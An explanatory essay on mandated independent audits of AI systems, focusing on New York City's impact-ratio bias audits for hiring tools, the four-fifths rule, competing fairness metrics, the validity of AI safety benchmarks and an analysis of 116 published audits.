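# Legally required independent audits of AI systems when there is no agreed way to measure

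## What an audit is and why it needs something to measure against

An audit is an independent examination of an organisation, its records or one of its systems against a stated standard, so that outsiders can rely on the result. The familiar kind examines company accounts. Over the past decade or so, researchers, journalists and consultants have also used the word for examinations of AI systems, including software that scores job applicants or estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, and more recently the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. Some lawmakers now require such audits. New York City has required them since 2023 for hiring software that scores or selects candidates. In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require yearly audits of the largest AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

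Financial auditors share a set of rules and apply them in much the same way. AI auditors mostly lack such rules, and none are generally accepted for deciding whether a hiring tool is fair or an AI model is safe to release. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) lists the absence of standard audit tools and metrics among the field's obstacles. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), which draws on experience of auditing under the New York City law, describes "little to no agreed upon practices" for audits meant to establish compliance.

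### The parts of an audit

According to the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) *2021 Handbook Volume 3*, an audit requires a subject to examine, a criterion to examine it against, evidence, and a written conclusion. It also requires three parties: the auditor, the organisation responsible for the subject (the auditee), and at least one reader other than the auditee who will use the conclusion.

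When a company reports 40 million dollars of sales for the year, the subject of the audit is its trading. The audit criterion, the standard against which the auditor judges, is a set of accounting rules, including one that settles whether a sale counts when the customer orders, when the goods arrive or when the money does. The evidence is contracts, delivery notes and bank records. The auditor concludes whether the accounts are free from material misstatement, and a bank can rely on that conclusion to lend without seeing the delivery notes itself. Without the rule about when a sale counts, the auditor could still confirm that the delivery notes exist and add them up, but could not say whether 40 million is the right figure.

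The IAASB considers a criterion suitable if it is relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. A reliable criterion gives reasonably consistent results when different auditors use it in similar circumstances. Suitable criteria can still differ. In the board's example, one company might measure customer satisfaction by the number of complaints resolved to the customer's satisfaction, and another by the number of repeat purchases within three months. Both measures are sensible, but they can give different results for the same company. Vague descriptions of expectations do not qualify as criteria, which would rule out much of what companies and governments have written about "responsible" AI.

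An auditor who lacks a suitable criterion cannot solve the problem by offering a lower level of assurance, the degree of confidence that a conclusion is meant to give its readers. A lower level takes less work, but under the IAASB's framework a criterion that is unsuitable for the higher level is also unsuitable for the lower one. The accountant can narrow the audit to some aspect of the subject for which a good criterion exists, or find or develop another criterion. Failing that, the client can ask for a different kind of engagement, and the accountant then avoids presenting the report as an audit. A legal mandate makes this last option harder, because the auditee needs a document labelled an audit by a certain date, whether or not suitable criteria exist. Plenty of firms can supply one. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation, links a fast-developing industry of AI auditors to the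 business opportunities that policy activity has created.

### Three jobs under one name

Bogen (2025) observes in *Assessing AI* that people use "auditing", "evaluation" and "assurance" interchangeably, and that this ambiguity contributes to mismatched expectations. The laws discussed here use "audit" for at least three different tasks.

One type of audit work is calculation, where the law specifies which number to calculate and the auditor calculates it. New York City's audit is largely of this type. It centers on the impact ratio, which is one group's selection or scoring rate divided by the rate of the group with the highest rate. An auditor can calculate this ratio accurately without reaching a verdict on the system. Accountants call this type of work "agreed-upon procedures". The practitioner carries out steps agreed with the client and reports the factual findings without drawing a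 conclusion from them.

Another is the compliance check, which compares what a company did with what it had to do or said it would do. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor examines whether a developer has met the act's requirements, one of which is to follow its own published safety framework, meaning its rules for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk. The auditor therefore has a criterion and can find that a company fell short of it. But a company that promised very little can still comply, so a clean result is only as meaningful as the promises it was checked against.

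The remaining job is to judge whether a system is safe or fair, and I suspect most people think of this when they hear that an AI system has been audited. It requires a criterion about the system and its effects, which checking paperwork carefully can't replace. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) combines the last two jobs. It focuses on developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models (several US laws define these as models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations). It calls for auditors to verify a developer's claims about safety and security and to evaluate the developer's systems and practices against relevant standards. It also says auditors should be free to set metrics and criteria, rather than only validate the ones a company has picked.

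For a compliance check or a judgement, the auditor can either test the system directly or review evidence that the auditee has produced. According to *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, direct testing guards better against rubber-stamping, while review is more efficient for large audits of companies that already have internal audit teams.

### Who audits, and at whose request

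A company's own staff carry out internal audits. They know the system and can fix what they find, but outsiders seldom see the results and, as Verma and colleagues note, tend not to regard them as credible. In a customer-commissioned audit, a buyer has a supplier's product checked. For example, an employer might ask a consultant to test hiring software before licensing it. The results go to the buyer, and the public may never hear of them. A third-party audit is done by someone outside the customer-supplier relationship. Hiring an outside firm does not by itself make an audit third-party. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* classes the work of outside contractors as self-assessment unless robust safeguards against conflicts of interest are in place.

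Any of these can be voluntary, and a company can then describe the result less cautiously than its auditor did, as a well-known case from hiring shows. HireVue sold software that assessed candidates through video interviews, to customers including Walmart and Goldman Sachs. After critics called its algorithms biased, it hired an auditing firm. According to The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021), HireVue announced in a January 2021 press release that its predictions "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". The report by the auditor, O'Neil Risk Consulting and Algorithmic Auditing (2021), is more guarded than that phrase. It describes the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb that treats an impact ratio below 0.8 as a sign of adverse impact, as a practical test. HireVue had no data on disability, religion or national origin, so the report's recommendations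 on those were "more exploratory".

Frontier developers have similar latitude. Brundage and colleagues write that developers who give outside assessors access to non-public information can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessment. A law can take those decisions away from the developer, but doing so does not give the auditor a criterion to measure against.

### Four agreements that can be missing

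"There is no standard" can mean several things, and they call for different remedies.

People may disagree about what a concept means. Of two people who oppose bias in hiring, one may want a tool to select men and women at similar rates, while the other wants it to recognise qualified men and qualified women equally well. A tool can meet either standard and fail the other. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of research on AI testing, warns that scores for such contested and shifting ideas create a false sense of certainty. With frontier models, the disputed word is "dangerous". The Illinois act defines catastrophic risk partly in numbers: more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident. But the model must also "materially contribute" to the harm, for instance through "expert-level assistance" with a biological weapon.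 The numbers don't settle whether a model that saves a trained biologist a month of reading contributes materially.

People can agree on the concept to measure and still disagree about the metric, which is the quantity to calculate. Suppose a tool selects 2% of men and 1% of women, and everyone agrees that unequal selection is the worry. The ratio of the selection rates is 0.5, which suggests a large disparity. But the difference between the rates is one percentage point and the ratio of the rejection rates is 0.99, which both make the disparity look small. For biological weapons, one tester might count a model's correct answers to virology exam questions, while another might measure how much further novices get in a laboratory with the model than without it. The laboratory study is closer to what people fear, but it takes much longer.

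An audit also needs a threshold, the value of the metric at which a result becomes unacceptable. Under the four-fifths rule, a tool that selects 50 of 100 men falls below the threshold if it selects 39 of 100 women and meets it if it selects 40. That threshold is arbitrary, as most thresholds are, but it is definite. New York City requires the ratio but sets no value at which a tool fails. For frontier models, the Illinois General Assembly left each large developer to define its own thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. Bogen advises evaluators to fix the threshold before they run the test. Anyone who has already seen the result can find reasons to choose a threshold that the result meets.

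The least visible gap is in the test procedure. Two auditors who both calculate impact ratios and apply the 0.8 threshold can reach opposite results on the same hiring tool if one uses a single employer's applicants and the other pools the applicants of every employer that bought it. Results for frontier models depend heavily on elicitation, the effort a tester makes to bring out the most a model can do, including how many attempts the model gets and whether it can use tools. The form of the questions also matters. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared how language models rank on different benchmarks, which are sets of test items with a scoring rule. One benchmark for refusal (whether a model declines harmful requests) used multiple-choice questions. Its ranking of the models was more similar to the rankings from other multiple-choice tests than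 to those from refusal tests in which the models wrote free answers and another AI model graded them. In the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks analysed, a shared answer format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared concept did.

### Whether the number means what it claims to mean

Even with all four agreements in place, everybody could have agreed on a poor measure. Psychologists have long had to test for things nobody can observe directly, such as personality, and they call a test's fitness for this construct validity. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) defines it as whether a test measures the phenomenon it is meant to measure. The designer of a test of "reasoning" or "bias" has to justify inferring the trait from the answers, a problem that hardly arises with a ruler. Often nobody has given that justification. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites a review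 in which more than half of the benchmarks used a contested definition of their concept or none, and a little under half came with no reported justification or evidence of validity.

One check is whether tests meant to measure the same thing agree with each other more than they agree with tests of other things. Desai and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks to find out, and kept 48 of the benchmarks for their main analysis. Tests of capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge ranked the models similarly, but the reasoning tests agreed so closely with the knowledge tests that they may not be measuring separate abilities. Safety tests did worse, with correlations between rankings often near zero or negative among benchmarks for bias, for refusal and for detecting unsafe content.

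The most awkward finding for auditors is that the models' ranking on BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, tracked their ranking on reasoning tests more closely than their ranking on other bias tests. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report for a new commercial model. One item states that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks which of them is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model that chooses "John" may be prejudiced, or it may just read carelessly. An auditor could therefore report a correctly calculated rise in the score, and readers would mistake better reasoning for greater fairness.

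Weak agreement between safety tests does not prove that the tests are bad. Desai and colleagues point out that a concept like bias may have several aspects that need not vary together, and that what counts as safe can depend on the user and the setting. I think this is right, but it doesn't much help the reader of an audit, who sees one number under one label. The impact ratio raises a milder form of the same problem. It measures a difference in selection rates exactly, but it is doubtful whether that measurement can show that a system is "unbiased".

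### Two expectations of compulsory audits

One response is that lawmakers should not wait for a standard, because mandated audits will produce one through practice. Auditors would try methods, regulators and critics would see the results, and the better methods would spread. The idea has some theoretical support. Verma and colleagues cite the accounting scholar Michael Power, who describes auditing as "an active process of making things auditable", in which people negotiate what will count as acceptable knowledge. Brundage and colleagues likewise expect a working audit system to revise its standards based on real-world outcomes. Farley and Lansang (2025), in *AI Auditing*, argue that government-mandated audits could deliver accountability if they have professional auditors, established standards and government oversight. If mandates do produce a standard, auditors' methods should converge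 over time, their reports should become easier to compare, and audits should become harder to pass without real work.

The opposing view is that requiring audits without a standard produces paperwork that reassures people without informing them. Critics call this "audit-washing", after "greenwashing". The term was in use by September 2022, when Goodman and Trehu published *AI Audit Washing and Accountability*, on the audits that governments were then adopting or considering. *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (2024) uses the term "safety washing" for the same concern and proposes a permanent body to write and update audit standards, as other industries have. Even Brundage and colleagues, who want far more auditing, warn that it could deteriorate into a "checkbox exercise". If this view is correct, we should find audit reports that satisfy the law but that no job applicant or regulator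 could act on.

The two outcomes can also arrive together, since practice may well settle on a standard that is merely easy to meet.

New York City's law offers the most evidence on which of these happens because it has been in force longest. Employers have published audits under it, and researchers and officials have examined their effects. Hiring was probably also the easier place to begin. The four-fifths rule had been part of US employment practice since 1978, and an impact ratio needs little more than counts of who applied and who got through. Two useful comparisons are European audit rules that leave the criteria open and a court settlement with Meta, Facebook's owner, that fixed them. The frontier laws come last and have the least evidence. Illinois's audit duty does not begin until January 2028, and its auditors will have no equivalent of the four-fifths rule.

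## The number New York City requires and what it leaves out

The New York City Council passed Local Law 144 in November 2021. The law bars employers from using an automated hiring tool (software that scores or selects candidates) unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets out the calculations for the audit.

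### How an auditor calculates the impact ratio

For tools that decide who advances, the auditor first calculates each group's selection rate, the number of people the tool selected divided by the number who applied. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues give an example in which 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 men and 40 women advance. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the impact ratio is 0.5/0.5 = 1 for men and 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 for women.

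Other tools give each candidate a score, and the employer decides how to use it. The auditor finds the median score of the whole sample and calculates the share of each group that scored above it, which the city calls the scoring rate. The rest of the calculation is the same.

The auditor does this separately for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two (called "intersectional categories" in the rules), such as Hispanic women. With the two sexes and seven racial and ethnic categories in the city's worked examples, there are 2 + 7 + 14 = 23 ratios. The combinations matter because the totals can hide a disparity. In one of the city's examples, a tool scores 168 applicants for "culture fit". The ratio is 0.82 for women overall but 0.33 for Asian women, because only three of the 12 Asian women scored above the median, compared with three-quarters of Hispanic men.

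Twelve people are very few, and the rules handle small groups awkwardly. An auditor may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, as long as the published summary explains why and still gives the group's size and rate. Because the limit is a percentage rather than a headcount, the auditor must report a ratio for a group of four people in the culture-fit example, where they make up 2.4% of the data. In the city's other example, which has 2,571 applicants, the auditor could leave out the ratio for a group of 51.

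In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2024), who work for Eticas.ai, a company that sells bias audits, object to the 2% rule for another reason. Some groups make up less than 2% of New York's population. If a tool's applicants mirrored the city, an auditor could leave out Native Americans and Pacific Islanders entirely and, once the data were split by sex, people of two or more races as well. They would abolish the rule, which would bring the smallest groups back into the tables, but one or two people could substantially change those groups' ratios.

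Under this law, an employer whose tool gets a ratio of 0.3 can publish the figure and keep using the tool. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a list of answers for employers, confirms that a bad result does not oblige an employer to change anything. Federal, state and city discrimination laws still apply, but the department refers discrimination claims to the city's Commission on Human Rights.

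### The four-fifths rule as a borrowed threshold

Readers of an audit therefore have to choose their own threshold, usually 0.8. That figure comes from the four-fifths rule, which federal agencies set out in 1978 in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino describe the law as relying on the "80/20 rule", although the city's rules contain no such figure.

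The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal employment discrimination law, has called the four-fifths rule "merely a rule of thumb". It was never a definition of discrimination. A low ratio can lead to a claim of disparate impact, which means harm to a group from a practice that looks neutral, whatever the employer intended. *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (Knappenberger, 2026) describes the traditional course of such a case. The plaintiff shows that a specific policy caused a significant disparity. The employer can answer that the policy serves a legitimate business purpose, and the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative exists. New York City adopted the ratio from this tradition without the 0.8 threshold or the legal argument that follows a low ratio.

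Even as a rule of thumb, 0.8 has problems, some of which Fred Oswald of Rice University described in a public comment on the city's first draft, the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2022). Selection rates of 1.5% and 2% violate the rule, while rates of 76% and 95% satisfy it, though the second gap is 38 times as wide in percentage points. In the second case, the tool rejects 24% of one group and 5% of the other, so members of the first group are almost five times as likely to be rejected.

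The rule also doesn't account for sample size. A significance test estimates how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one if the tool treated both groups alike. When 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, chance would produce such a gap roughly 16% of the time, so the result is weak evidence that the tool treats them differently. When 500 of 1,000 men and 400 of 1,000 women advance, the ratio is still 0.8, but chance would produce such a gap less than once in 100,000 times.

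The two methods can flag different groups in the same audit. The table below shows three rows from the city's example of a résumé-screening tool, with a standard significance test added.

| Group | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio | Odds of so large a gap by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 215 of 412 | 52.2% | 1.00 | (comparison group) |
| Black men | 95 of 226 | 42.0% | 0.806 | About 1 in 70 |
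| Native American or Alaska Native women | 7 of 17 | 41.2% | 0.789 | More than 1 in 3 |

The four-fifths rule flags only the 17 women, whose ratio would have been 0.90 if the tool had selected one more of them. The rule passes the Black men, although the evidence of a real gap is much stronger for them. An auditor who allowed for the 13 comparisons in the full table would, however, treat odds of 1 in 70 more cautiously. Because the 17 women are less than 2% of the applicants, the auditor could leave out their ratio, which is the only one in the example below 0.8.

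Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that fixed thresholds generally raise false alarms in small groups and miss disparities in large ones. Ferrara would replace them with tests that adapt to the size of the group and identify when there are too few data for any finding. Significance tests can mislead as well. With 100,000 applicants in each group, selection rates of 50% and 49.5% differ significantly, but few people would call a ratio of 0.99 a problem. A careful auditor would report both the size of the gap and the uncertainty around it. The city requires only the size of the gap, expressed as a ratio, and the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has set no specific requirement for statistical significance. But employers must publish the number of applicants and the selection rate for each group, so a reader who knows some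 statistics can run a significance test.

### The federal retreat from disparate impact

The threshold that readers borrow from the EEOC's guidelines is losing its official backing. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority. In June 2026, Knappenberger reports, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the guidelines are unconstitutional because they allow liability for effects alone and push employers towards race-based decisions. The office would presume that selection procedures such as aptitude tests are related to the job unless they are irrational or arbitrary. According to the law firm Husch Blackwell, former leaders of the enforcement agencies reply that the Supreme Court has long treated the ban on disparate impact as compatible with the ban on intentional discrimination, and that the office's opinion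 relies on a concurrence by Justice Scalia that no other justice joined.

The EEOC also plans to rescind the interpretive parts of the Uniform Guidelines. Before the commission had issued a final rule, National Law Review gave projected dates of November 2026 for final action and January 2027 for the change to take effect. Other agencies could continue to apply the guidelines. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal went to the White House for review. Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* reports that the Federal Trade Commission has also given up disparate-impact cases.

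Workers can still sue for disparate impact under the Civil Rights Act, where Congress codified it in 1991. Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026) that the act's disparate-impact provisions cover AI screening. The law firm Ogletree Deakins notes that the EEOC's agenda states an intention and does not change existing law, and DLA Piper's *US federal* advises employers to keep monitoring for adverse impact. The four-fifths rule is now probably best understood as a convention that employers and auditors share, with little federal enforcement behind it.

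Rescinding the guidelines would not change any New York City audit, since the city never adopted the 0.8 threshold. On December 8, 2026, the EEOC voted 2–1 to stop requiring large companies to report their workers' race, ethnicity and sex each year, according to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026). That decision could cause more trouble because the city's rules define their demographic categories by reference to the form used for those reports, the EEO-1. The city may have to write the categories into its own rules.

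### What the median can hide

For tools that give scores, the impact ratio compares how often each group scores above the median, so it can miss disparities among the highest scorers. Suppose 100 men and 100 women take an online assessment, and 50 of each score above the median. Both scoring rates are 50%, so an auditor who follows the rules correctly will report an impact ratio of 1.0, which would pass any minimum threshold. If the employer then hires the ten highest scorers, and they are nine men and one woman, the selection rates are 9% and 1%, and the ratio among the people hired is 0.11.

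Filippi, Zannone and colleagues raised this problem in *Local Law 144* (2023), while the rules were still in draft. They worked at Holistic AI, a company that carries out these audits. The city had first proposed comparing the groups' average scores, then switched to comparing the share of each group above the median. The paper shows that both measures can miss a large difference. In one constructed example, two groups have the same average and the same median, but one group's scores cluster in the middle while the other's are spread out. Both of the city's ratios are exactly 1. Yet an employer with a high cut-off would take mostly people from the spread-out group, and an employer with a low cut-off would reject mostly people from it.

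Their alternatives use the impact ratio at every possible cut-off. Let R(p) be a group's ratio when the employer rejects the lowest-scoring share p of all applicants. The city's audit calculates R(0.5) and nothing else. Filippi and colleagues propose two summaries of the whole curve:

- AucDI, the average of R(p) over all values of p from 0 to 1.
- PfDI, the share of values of p at which R(p) is at least 0.8.

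Both can give extra weight to the cut-offs that employers are likely to use.

They then tested the metrics on 77,460 candidates from a recruitment company, which had ten models that scored candidates from 0 to 100 and used a cut-off of 50. Checking each model for sex and for ethnicity gave 20 settings. In four of them, at least one group's ratio was on one side of 0.8 at the median score and on the other side at the company's real cut-off. In three of those four, the ratio was above 0.8 at the median but below 0.8 at the real cut-off. With one model, for example, candidates of two or more ethnicities had a ratio of 0.85 at the median and 0.75 at the real cut-off. In the fourth, Asian candidates had a ratio just under 0.8 at the median and 0.91 at the real cut-off.

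The alternatives misclassified some of these cases. AucDI stayed above 0.8 in two of the three where the median had concealed a disparity. PfDI was below 0.8 in all three, but it was also well below 0.8 for the Asian candidates, whose real ratio was 0.91. Filippi and colleagues recommend calculating several metrics, but say it is better to test at the employer's cut-off when it is known. For a single employer this seems plainly right, and it would have produced the 0.11 in the hiring example. It is harder for a vendor whose customers each choose their own cut-off, which may be part of the median's appeal.

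### Why fairness has no single metric

Even when an auditor tests at the right cut-off, the impact ratio doesn't show whether the tool selected qualified people. Suppose 50 of 100 people in group A and 25 of 100 in group B are qualified for a job. A tool that makes no mistakes selects exactly those people, and its impact ratio is 0.25/0.50 = 0.5. To reach 0.8, the tool could still select all 50 qualified people from A but add 15 unqualified people from B, or it could select only 31 people from A and turn away 19 who are qualified. A tool that picks people at random will have a ratio close to 1. Liz O'Sullivan of the audit company Parity warned the city about such tools in a comment on the 2022 draft, calling their fairness "trivial".

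The obvious remedy is to compare the tool's errors instead of its selections. But a tool can make several kinds of error, and people reasonably care about different ones. A qualified applicant wants the same chance of selection as qualified people in other groups. An employer wants selected candidates to be equally likely to be qualified, regardless of group. It would also seem unfair if unqualified people from one group were selected more often than those from another.

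In 2016 Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved that a tool that estimates the probability of some outcome generally can't meet three conditions at once. First, a given score should mean the same probability in every group. Second, people who turn out to have the outcome should have the same average score in every group. Third, the same should be true of people who turn out not to have it. All three can hold only if the tool predicts perfectly or the outcome is equally common in every group.

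Alexandra Chouldechova, writing in 2017 about tools that predict whether defendants will reoffend, gave a formula that shows why for yes-or-no decisions. In hiring terms, let p be the share of a group that is qualified (the base rate). Let PPV be the tool's precision, the share of selected people who are qualified. Let FNR be the share of qualified people the tool rejects, and FPR the share of unqualified people it selects. Then, within any group:

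FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The formula follows from counting people. The share of the group that is both qualified and selected is p × (1 − FNR). Multiplying this by (1 − PPV)/PPV gives the share of the group that is unqualified but selected, and dividing by 1 − p gives the share of unqualified people who are selected.

Suppose a good but imperfect tool is used on the same two groups, with a precision of 80% and a false negative rate of 20% in both. It selects 40 qualified and 10 unqualified people from group A, and 20 qualified and five unqualified people from group B. The false positive rate is 10/50 = 20% in A and 5/75 = 6.7% in B, so an unqualified person in A is three times as likely to be selected. An engineer can equalise those rates only by letting the precision or the false negative rate differ between the groups. Removing every error would meet all the error-based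 criteria, but the impact ratio would still be 0.5.

The choice of metric is partly a choice about what fairness means, and New York City made it without explaining why. One decent argument for the city's choice is that an auditor can calculate the impact ratio without knowing who was truly qualified, as Galdon Clavell and González Sendino acknowledge. Employers rarely know this about the people they rejected, because they never saw them work. They have only past human judgements, which may be biased. If managers have underrated people from one group for years, a tool that copies the managers will look accurate when the auditor checks it against their ratings, but the impact ratio would still show the gap between groups.

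But the ratio would show the same gap if the groups' qualifications really differed. A low ratio is a reason to check whether the tool selects for something the job requires. The 1978 guidelines told employers how to demonstrate this, but Local Law 144 has no such step.

### Whether a crude common number allows comparison

One could still defend the city's approach, because a crude number may be useful if everyone reports the same one. Investors routinely compare companies by profit, which is also a crude measure. Job applicants could compare employers, and officials could look first at the tools with the lowest ratios. If auditors chose their own metrics, vendors would look for the ones that made their tools look best.

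The defence works only if the same ratio means roughly the same thing in different audits, and often it doesn't. In the example with ten jobs, software that gives the employer scores has a ratio of 1.0. If the same software ranked the same applicants in the same order but only marked the top ten as "advance", it would count as a selection tool and its ratio would be 0.11.

The city also allows an auditor to combine data from employers that hire for different positions, and O'Sullivan warned that a tool could look fair overall while discriminating in one occupation. Suppose a tool selects 80 of 100 women and 60 of 100 men for nursing jobs, and 10 of 100 women and 30 of 100 men for engineering jobs. Across both jobs, it selects 90 of 200 women and 90 of 200 men, so the ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 1.0. For engineering alone, the ratio is 0.33.

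Auditors have not all used the same definition. Each group's rate is supposed to be divided by the highest group's rate, so no ratio should be above 1. Gerchick and colleagues collected 116 audits published under the law and found at least one ratio above 1 in 54% of them, mainly because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison group. Most of the affected audits came from a single firm. Some employers also appear to have published results from the same underlying analysis. If so, comparing their ratios does not show how the employers differ.

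A reader can correct a wrong denominator from the published counts, but can't recover the scores behind a median or separate jobs that the auditor has combined. The most defensible comparison is between successive audits of one tool at one employer, for the same jobs and at the same cut-off. If the ratio falls from 0.9 to 0.6 over thousands of applicants, something has changed in the tool or in who applied, and the employer should be able to explain which. Ranking employers by impact ratio would be much harder to interpret, because the ranking would mix differences in bias with differences in applicants, cut-offs and auditors' habits.

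## The data auditors received and what the published bias audits show

An impact ratio depends on both the formula and whose applications the auditor counts. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection specified the formula in some detail but gave employers, vendors and auditors considerable freedom over the data.

### Historical, pooled and test data

An audit normally uses historical data, meaning records of how the tool scored or selected real candidates. Either the employer or the vendor can supply these records. In the city's résumé-screening example, the vendor gives the auditor data it has collected from several employers. An employer may rely on such pooled data if it contributed its own records or has never used the tool. The rules set no minimum share for the employer's own applicants, so they can be a tiny part of the pool. An employer can also limit the records to one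 region or a few months, although the audit should explain why.

Any data other than historical data counts as test data. An employer may use it when there is too little historical data for a "statistically significant" audit, a phrase the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection leaves auditors to interpret. The department has also set no requirements for test data, to allow flexibility while good practice develops. The published summary has to explain why the auditor used test data and where it came from. An employer with three years of adequate records can't switch to test data. The rules slightly reward an employer for never asking applicants for their race or sex, because its records then don't show who belongs to which group and it can use test data.

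How much an auditor can check depends on the form of the data. *Access Denied* (2025), a study of data access for outside auditors, describes auditors who receive only total counts for each group and can't see the underlying data or query the model. Such an auditor can catch an arithmetic mistake but would not notice if the vendor had left out a month of applicants. An auditor with individual records can look for gaps and duplicates and separate one job from another. An auditor who also has access to the tool can rescore a sample of applicants to see whether the scores match the records. New York requires none of this access, and Gerchick and colleagues found that published audits did not usually state what access the auditor had.

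*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) also notes that the rules don't specify whether the audit covers the tool alone or the whole decision process around it. If recruiters sometimes overrule the software, a record of who advanced reflects their choices as well as the tool's output.

### The 116 published audits

Gerchick and colleagues tried to collect every audit published between July 2023, when enforcement began, and early November 2024. Six researchers spent hundreds of hours on the work. They searched employers' careers pages, job adverts and privacy policies, and when they found a report on an auditor's website, they used it to find others by the same firm. The law prescribes no format, so they extracted tables from PDFs and web pages with software where possible and otherwise by hand, then checked every entry against the original. Where a selection rate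 didn't match the counts beside it, they recorded the figures as published. They dropped one report because it disappeared from the web before they had saved a copy.

The team collected 44 reports, posted by 31 organisations and covering tools from 22 vendors. Eleven auditors carried out the audits. Each audit covers one tool for one position, and a report can contain several, so the 44 reports contained 116 audits. Two members of the team worked for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which campaigns against discrimination in hiring, but the team published its data and code so that others can check the results.

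Some employers seem to have published the same analysis, so the 116 audits are not all independent. Gerchick and colleagues call these repeats "silent duplicates" because nothing in the reports identifies them. All of them were in audits by DCI Consulting Group, mostly of HireVue's tools for employers such as JetBlue and Pfizer. Percentages calculated across all the audits therefore give extra weight to DCI's practices.

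In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. These low ratios were all for racial groups or combinations of race and sex, not for sex alone. Gerchick and colleagues also treated each tool's results by sex, by race and by combination as separate sets, and 23% of the sets contained a low ratio. In 41% of those, a non-White group's rate was less than four-fifths of a White group's. The other 59% showed no clear pattern in which groups did worse. The team excluded two of HackerRank's tools, one of which detects plagiarism, because being selected by them is undesirable for an applicant.

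The 53% is less alarming than it may seem, because a full audit contains 23 ratios, many of them for small groups whose rates vary a lot by chance. If each ratio had a 4% chance of falling below 0.8, independently of the others, about 60% of full audits would contain at least one low ratio. The 53% is therefore compatible with an earlier study that Gerchick and colleagues cite, in which Lucas Wright and others examined 13 reports and found that 96% of the ratios exceeded 0.8. In a typical published audit, most ratios are above 0.8 and perhaps one or two are below it.

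### Applicants whose race or sex is unknown

In 83% of the audits, race or sex was missing for some of the applicants the tool had assessed, and in several audits, applicants with missing data far outnumbered the rest. Auditors exclude these applicants from these ratios, but the city requires employers to publish how many there are.

Suppose a tool selects 200 of 400 men and 180 of 400 women, so the ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.90. Another 200 applicants did not give their sex, and the tool selected 40 of them. The table shows how the ratio depends on the sex of these applicants.

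| Who the 200 applicants were | Men selected | Women selected | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown, so the auditor leaves them out | 200 of 400 (50%) | 180 of 400 (45%) | 0.90 |
| 100 men and 100 women, with 20 of each selected | 220 of 500 (44%) | 200 of 500 (40%) | 0.91 |
| All women | 200 of 400 (50%) | 220 of 600 (36.7%) | 0.73 |
| The 40 selected were men, the 160 rejected were women | 240 of 440 (54.5%) | 180 of 560 (32.1%) | 0.59 |
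| The 40 selected were women, the 160 rejected were men | 200 of 560 (35.7%) | 220 of 440 (50%) | 1.40 |

In the last row, men are the disadvantaged group, with an impact ratio of 0.71. The published 0.90 is therefore consistent with a serious disparity in either direction.

Gerchick and colleagues did a similar calculation for the real audits. For each group in turn, they supposed that every applicant with missing information belonged to it. If the tool selected *s* of the group's *n* known members, and *x* applicants are missing, the group's true selection rate must be between *s*/(*n* + *x*), if the tool rejected everyone who was missing, and (*s* + *x*)/(*n* + *x*), if it selected them all. Dividing both by the published rate of the most selected group gives a lower and an upper bound for the impact ratio. For the women in the example, the bounds are 0.60 and 1.27. (The true minimum is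 slightly lower, at 0.59, because the method holds the men's rate fixed.)

Among audits that disclosed the number of applicants whose demographics were unknown, 70% of impact ratios had a lower bound below 0.8. If those applicants had the same demographic mix as the others, the figure would fall to 28%.

Neither figure estimates how many tools discriminate. The first rests on an assumption that can't hold for every group at once, since the same missing applicants can't all be Asian and all be Black. Gerchick and colleagues accept that it probably doesn't hold in practice. They chose it because it assumes the least, and because earlier research suggests that people who withhold their details aren't a representative sample either. The 70% is best read as the share of published ratios for which a result below 0.8 can't be ruled out.

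The bounds are much wider for small groups, and even modest gaps in the data make the figures for the smallest groups almost meaningless. In the city's own résumé-screening example, 250 of 2,821 applicants were of unknown race or sex. By this method, the ratio for women as a whole can't fall below 0.81, so the missing applicants hardly matter. For the 17 Native American or Alaska Native women, the ratio could be anything from 0.05 to 1.84.

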